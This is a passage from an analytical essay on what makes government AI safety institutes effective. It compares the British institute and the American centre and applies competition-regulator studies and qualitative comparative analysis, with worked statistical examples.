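Security agencies also tend to want secrecy. When an institute keeps its results secret, outside researchers can't find its mistakes, other countries can't reuse its methods, and businesses don't learn which products are weak. Secrecy may also hurt recruitment, since researchers value publications when they look for their next job. The most direct evidence that publication helps is the wide use of Inspect, the British institute's free evaluation software. It is plausible that published findings make developers fix faults sooner, but there is no direct evidence,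 because developers seldom reveal when they learned of a fault and when they repaired it.

### The British and American institutes compared

The two founding institutes are the best available pair to compare because they began in the same month, test many of the same models and cannot compel anyone. The British institute has the stronger public record. It has published more work, developers credit it with finding more flaws, and other agencies make more visible use of it.

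| | British institute | American centre |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | November 2023 | November 2023 |
| Power to compel companies | None | None |
| Annual funding, 2026 | £66 million | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan |
| Staff, mid-2026 | About 200 | Probably 65 or fewer |
| Leadership, 2026 | Interim director, later a chief executive | Two directors gone by July, then an acting one |
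| Publishing since June 2026 | Continued | Mostly halted, except on Chinese models |
| Security agencies | Review its tests and use the results | Share its testing; the NSA runs a separate process |
| Developers tested | Mostly foreign | Mostly domestic |

The American and British centres both lack legal powers and are similar in age, so neither factor explains why the American centre is less effective. The American centre belongs to the government that has authority over most leading developers, and it had agreements with all the large ones, but these advantages didn't give it much influence.

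Comparing the British and American bodies cannot show which of the remaining differences matters most, because they differ in money and at least five other ways, and these differences affect each other. A small budget means few staff, and the loss of two directors makes hiring harder. A ban on publishing hides whatever the remaining staff achieve, so the British record may look better partly because secret American findings are missing from the comparison.

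Leadership shows how easily such a pair can mislead. The American centre has had no permanent head since July 2026, but that alone may not explain its troubles. The British institute had only an interim director from September 2025 until at least the following June, when it advertised for a permanent one, and it kept publishing. Its other senior people stayed, and under the advertised arrangement the director shares the leadership equally with a chief research officer, who leads the science. The American centre's acting head also runs the whole of NIST. The lack of a permanent head probably does less harm where somebody else already directs the research.

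Comparing the same body at different dates removes many of these differences. The American centre received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026. It published joint evaluations of two leading American models in late 2024 but stopped publishing most assessments in June 2026. Lack of money therefore can't explain the change, but the White House order can. Similarly, the British institute lost access to some new models in September 2026 although its staff and budget did not shrink, so the cause was outside the institute.

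Such comparisons work best for sudden events and are of little use for gradual changes, such as the effect of a larger budget on the quality of tests. If Congress doubled the centre's budget and changed nothing else, the following two years would help show that effect. But the House bill would change the centre's legal status at the same time, so the effect of the money could not be isolated.

### What older regulators show

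AI institutes are too new to show whether independence improves a public body's work, so the best evidence comes from competition authorities, which police mergers and cartels. Dozens of countries have one, and they do similar work under different laws. In *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making*, Koop and Hanretty (2018), who also built the revised index of formal independence, compared the authorities of 30 OECD countries using 315 yearly observations from 2005 to 2014. They counted an authority as a new case whenever a reform changed its legal position, which produced 46 cases.

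Koop and Hanretty measured quality by the ratings in the Global Competition Review, a trade publication that gives each authority between one and five stars a year. It surveys lawyers, economists and others who deal with the authorities, and its editors adjust the ratings after conducting interviews and reviewing budgets and caseloads. Koop and Hanretty preferred this to prices or market shares, which depend on much besides the regulator. The ratings are also stable, with a correlation of 0.96 between consecutive years.

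Their model treats quality as a hidden quantity that earns an authority another star each time it crosses a threshold. Leaving out the terms that were not statistically significant, the estimate in their preferred version is:

quality = 0.76 × independence + 0.98 × powers + 0.84 × ln(staff) + 2.03 × government effectiveness − 0.70 × accountability

The researchers scored each authority's independence, powers and accountability from its statute. Accountability here means legal duties to report to politicians, such as submitting annual plans, budgets and accounts. Government effectiveness is a World Bank measure of how well a country's public services work in general.

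An authority that was average in every respect had a 20 per cent chance of four stars or more. An otherwise average authority in the top fifth for independence had a chance of just over 40 per cent, and being in the top fifth for powers had a comparable effect. For one in the top fifth for accountability, the chance was 11.6 per cent, though this result was not significant in every version of the model. Generic reporting duties may take up staff time or give politicians another way to exert influence. Koop and Hanretty did not test the effect of an institute choosing to publish its findings for everyone, which is different from a reporting duty.

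The average authority gained less from another 100 staff than from stronger independence. A small body would gain more from the same increase, because the model uses the logarithm of staff numbers. Going from 65 people to 165 would add 0.84 × ln(165/65) ≈ 0.78 to the hidden quality, slightly more than a full point of independence would. Nobody has shown that the same relation holds for AI testers, but if it did, the American centre would gain about as much from 100 more staff as from a much better statute.

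There are also large exceptions to the average. Germany's Federal Cartel Office has one of the lower independence scores in the sample (−1.44), yet its rating rose from four stars to five. Mexico's authority had the highest score (2.17) after a 2013 reform, but its rating stayed at three stars. A capable civil service can probably make up for a weak statute, as the large coefficient on government effectiveness also suggests.

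Koop and Hanretty expect their findings to hold for other regulators. The main obstacle to applying them to AI institutes is that the study excluded every authority that was part of a ministry, on the ground that such a body differs in kind from an independent agency with a low score. The British and Canadian institutes are ministry units, so the study offers no evidence on what they would gain by leaving. Competition authorities also enforce laws, while most AI institutes only test and advise. The lawyers who rate a competition authority see its work at first hand, but the only comparable group for AI testers is the developers, who have a stake in the ratings. Koop and Hanretty add that regulators of a single industry face a greater risk of capture by it. For AI institutes, this makes independence from developers at least as important as independence from ministers.

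Other research on competition authorities is less encouraging because its findings conflict. *Does Independence Affect Regulatory Performance*, a statistical study of national authorities in the EU, found that formally more independent ones investigated more cases and issued more decisions. But Mattia Guidi's book on 27 EU countries between 1993 and 2009 concludes that autonomy from government can hardly be linked to better regulatory output. The two use different measures, which may explain part of the disagreement. An authority with many cases may be good at finding cartels, or its market may have many cartels because earlier enforcement failed.

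Another difficulty is that a statute affects results only indirectly. *Shall the law set them free* (Hanretty and Koop 2013) describes a chain from formal independence to actual independence, then to decisions and finally to outcomes, which a weak link at any point breaks. *De facto independence after delegation* (Maggetti 2007) studied the first link. As Gilardi and Maggetti summarise the result, formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice.

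In practice, older agencies tended to be more independent from politicians, which is discouraging for AI institutes, since they are at most three years old. The agencies most independent of industry took an active part in European networks of regulators, where they gained expertise and allies. The International Network could offer the same to small institutes that now rely on developers for explanations, though so far it has mostly produced joint tests and guidance.

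Britain's Financial Services Authority was independent on paper and in practice, employed more than 2,500 people and had strong powers over the banks. It still failed to prevent the financial crisis of 2008, so these conditions together were not sufficient. Critics blamed its light-touch approach. Gilardi and Maggetti call research on agencies' performance inconclusive overall, partly because regulators' goals are vague and partly because politicians, firms and consumers disagree about what good regulation is.

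### Looking for combinations

Koop and Hanretty used regression, which estimates what a condition adds while everything else stays the same. Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) looks for combinations of conditions that successful cases share. It suits problems where conditions work only together, or where different combinations lead to the same result. Maggetti used QCA in his study of independence and again in later work on finance and competition regulators in the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland. In the later work, he found that independence from politicians in practice was necessary for an agency to have the greatest influence on new laws.

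The table shows how the method works with six invented institutes and three conditions.

| Institute | Money | Free to publish | Access to models | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| E | No | Yes | No | No |
| F | No | No | Yes | No |

A and B differ only in access, and both are effective, so access makes no difference to an institute that has money and may publish. A and C differ only in money, so money makes no difference to one that may publish and has access. The six cases therefore reduce to a short rule:

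effective = free to publish AND (money OR access)

Freedom to publish is necessary among the institutes in the table, since none succeeds without it. It is not sufficient, because E is free to publish and fails. The table covers six of the eight possible combinations of the three conditions, and lacks an institute with money alone and one with none of the conditions. If an institute of either kind succeeded, freedom to publish would no longer be necessary.

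Real conditions are seldom a plain yes or no, so researchers often give each case a score between 0 and 1. They then measure how consistently a condition x goes with an outcome y:

consistency = sum of min(x, y) / sum of x

A value of 1 means that no case scores higher on the condition than on the outcome. Researchers usually require a value of at least 0.8 before calling a condition sufficient.

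Nobody seems to have used qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) to study whether AI institutes work. In the nearest study, *Destined for Balance*, Sun and Chen (2025) examined why some countries centralise AI governance and others spread it among local governments and companies. They scored eight countries on income, research capacity and ethical risk. Strong research capacity went with decentralised governance. Adding up their published scores gives 2.91 / 3.38 ≈ 0.86.

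That result rests on very few countries. Singapore scores 0.52 on research capacity, just above the dividing line of 0.5, but only 0.18 on decentralisation. Leaving it out would raise the consistency from 0.86 to 0.95. Germany and Singapore are the only two countries that combine high income and strong research with low ethical risk, a combination with a consistency of about 0.82. When Sun and Chen raised their consistency threshold from 0.80 to 0.85, this combination dropped out, and their explanation of decentralised governance then required high ethical risk as well. They report that this result is not robust.

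Their measures also overlap. The decentralisation score counts open AI models, datasets and developer communities, while the research score counts papers, patents, AI systems and supercomputers. A country with a large AI industry will score high on both, which may be why China ranks as the most decentralised of the eight. Even a firmer result would show only why governments choose an arrangement, not whether it makes anyone safer.

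### A dozen institutes and 256 combinations

The eight conditions discussed here allow 2⁸ = 256 combinations, even if each is coded only as present or absent. A dozen institutes can cover at most 12 of them, leaving at least 244 (95 per cent) without a case. Researchers would have to guess the outcomes for those combinations, and in QCA these guesses determine how far a rule can be simplified.

The danger is that the method would still produce an answer. If all 12 institutes have different combinations of conditions, some rule will perfectly fit any division of them into successes and failures, but only one of the 2¹² = 4,096 possible divisions is correct.

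Chance would also make some conditions look important. Suppose that three of the 12 institutes are effective and that the toss of a coin decides whether an institute has each condition, so that none of the eight has anything to do with success. The three successful institutes would all share a particular condition with a probability of (1/2)³ = 1/8. The probability that they share at least one of the eight is:

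1 − (7/8)⁸ ≈ 0.66

In two cases out of three, a researcher would find at least one "necessary" condition that meant nothing.

There are few institutes to compare, and even less data on how well they have succeeded. Only the British and American institutes have a record long enough to judge, and most of the American record is secret. The others either started recently or have published too little, so a researcher would have to rate most outcomes by impression. Institutes well known for their publications would probably get higher scores. Freedom to publish would then look like a cause of success because the researcher had partly judged success by publications.

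Using fewer conditions helps. Three conditions allow eight combinations, and a dozen institutes might cover nearly all of them. Money, staff and pay could count as one condition because they nearly always go together. So could political backing and access in countries that depend on foreign developers. However, the analysis could then no longer distinguish between the merged conditions.

The same body could also be counted more than once. Koop and Hanretty got 46 cases from 30 countries by treating each legal version of an authority as a separate case. The American centre alone would provide at least three, one from before June 2025, one from then until June 2026, and one since. Those versions share staff, habits and reputation, so they would provide less information than three separate institutes. Some would also last only a few months, too short for a finding to reach a developer, lead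 to a repair and show up in the next test.
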